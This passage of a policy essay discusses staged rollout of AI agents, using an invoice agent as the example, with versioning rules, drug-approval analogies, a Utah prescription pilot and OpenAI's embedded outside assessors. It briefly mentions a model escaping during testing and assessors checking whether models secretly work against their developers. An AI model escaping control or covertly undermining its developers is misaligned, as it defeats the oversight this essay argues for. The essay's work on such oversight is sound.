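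The waiting offices lose whatever the agent would have saved them, and after three years many may refuse to keep waiting. The developer could pay them to wait, or replace those that leave with similar offices from the queue. The first 50 offices are as important as the waiting ones, since they will always have used the agent the longest and are likely to show a late harm first.

### What counts as a new version

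The schedule lasts more than three years, but AI developers replace models within weeks or months. A strict rule would send every new version back to the start, so none would ever finish, while a lax rule would let a new model inherit the old one's whole record.

The rule has to cover the software around the model as well as the model itself. OpenAI notes that this software, which it calls the harness, can change how the model uses tools, keeps track of information and recovers from mistakes. A change to the agent's tools or memory settings should therefore count as a new version even if the model stays the same.

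Some evidence can carry over when a system moves to a new setting. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) calculates how much for a self-driving car. In its example, 1,000 trouble-free test scenarios in the old setting count for about as much as 120 in the new one, even though the new setting is easier, with difficult conditions in 9 percent of cases instead of 14 percent. The benefit also levels off, so ten times as much old evidence would count for less than ten times as much.

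A reasonable compromise would start a new version at stage one while the old one stays at its current stage. The old version's clean record could partly reduce the number of copy-weeks the new version needs, but not the length of the hold period, because evidence about the old version does not make a late harm in the new one appear sooner. Urgent security fixes need an exception, so that a developer does not have to leave a known vulnerability open to keep its place in the schedule. The developer could install the fix everywhere at once, keep the existing caps, and restart the hold period only if an outside assessor judged the change substantial.

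Even with this compromise, the schedule would suit a specialised agent much better than a company's newest general model. Customers may accept three-year-old invoice software, but few would pay for a chatbot three years behind its competitors.

### Existing proposals and pilots

The schedule covers much of what the philosopher Ibo van de Poel recommends in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2016). He lists 16 conditions for introducing a technology whose risks people can discover only through use. They include containing and monitoring the risks, scaling up deliberately, and being able and willing to stop.

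He also requires that the people exposed know about the experiment, can influence it and can withdraw from it, that a democratically legitimate body approves it, and that someone reverses or compensates any harm. The schedule meets these conditions poorly, because the offices agree to take part but their suppliers do not. A small supplier could be badly hurt if the agent wrongly rejected its invoices. The developer could at least tell suppliers about the agent, give them a person to appeal to, and set aside money for compensation.

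Other proposals start from drug approval. *Safe before Sale* (2023), a report from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, draws on the FDA's methods. It argues that developers should have to show that their most capable models are safe before selling them, and that regulators should keep checking afterwards. Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell are more cautious in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They consider rules requiring developers to run a minimum set of experiments and obtain a government licence. They conclude that applying such rules in a simple way would suit frontier AI poorly, because the product is hard to define, nobody knows all the possible harms, risks can spread from one system to others, and several companies may share responsibility for a single system.

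The invoice agent avoids some of these objections because it is a single product with a narrow task. A general model has no equivalent of the indication on a drug's label. In *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025) regard this open-endedness as a main reason AI is hard to evaluate. They still think AI can borrow from medicine, particularly the databases in which doctors, patients and companies report side effects. Reports to one such database helped reveal that a COVID-19 vaccine could cause inflammation of the heart muscle, which led to a warning and different dosing advice for boys aged 12 to 17.

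In October 2026, Li and colleagues made a more modest proposal that AI providers should state what their safety evidence covers, including which configurations they tested, which people they studied and how long they followed them. This would be easy to do and would let customers see when the follow-up was short. It does not limit anyone's exposure, and a company that had followed nobody could comply by saying so. But for products meant to give personal advice or companionship over a long time, Li and colleagues also want evidence about sustained use. They would ask for much less from a tool with a single, limited task.

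Utah has tried staged autonomy with real patients. In a state pilot announced in January 2026, an AI system from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for common medicines. Doctors review the early renewals before the system acts alone. Renewals are a sensible place to start because a doctor has already chosen the drug.

Reviewing the early cases resembles the drafting stage for the invoice agent and has the same weakness. If doctors checked 250 renewals and found no dangerous errors, the error rate could still be as high as 1.2 percent by the rule of three. The doctors can also judge only the information in front of them. A patient whose kidneys were slowly getting worse might look fine at each renewal. Detecting that harm would mean following patients for months or years and comparing their health with that of patients whose doctors renewed their prescriptions.

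OpenAI's leaders have proposed steps that limit capability instead of use. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. Companies would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before crossing each limit, and the limits could rise as confidence in safety methods grew. This could help in cases where capping the number of users would not, such as when a model escapes during testing. But the proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits, and outsiders cannot verify the figures OpenAI has published on its preferred measure of capability.

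### Who decides, and who checks?

The developer should be free to narrow access at any time but, for the reasons Koh and Sanguanmoo give, someone else should decide when to widen it. For the invoice agent, an outside body would have to approve each new stage, and the existing cap would stay in place until it did.

Such a body must see the evidence to judge it. In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to let four organisations work inside the company as "embedded assessors". thezvi describes the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months investigating whether models could secretly work against their developers. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards). Transluce will spend six weeks studying the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, with a second study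 of about eight weeks planned for early 2027. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

This access to unreleased models, training data and monitoring records is more than outsiders usually get. Outside assessments have had an effect before. A recent METR report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's model development led to calls for new regulation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

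Many researchers said the programme fell well short of the "employee-like access" Altman had promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement over time.

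Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases OpenAI can approve each member of an assessment team. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assignment is narrower than the one METR proposed.

The rules on publication are mixed. thezvi quotes Apollo's statement that OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may also explain how the removals affect its conclusions. These terms are better than those for METR's June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, where METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the report before publication. But Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, so an important warning could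 remain private.

The bigger gap for late harms is that the assessors' first assessments cover training and internal use, so none will follow customers. thezvi also points out that none will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. The longest assignment with a stated length is four months, about a third of a one-year stage in the invoice example.

An assessor would need to stay for all four stages, receive the records directly, including those from the offices without the agent, and have the right to contact people who had stopped using the agent. If the developer pays for this work, it should pay in advance through the body that approves each stage, so that it cannot end the follow-up when the results are unfavorable.
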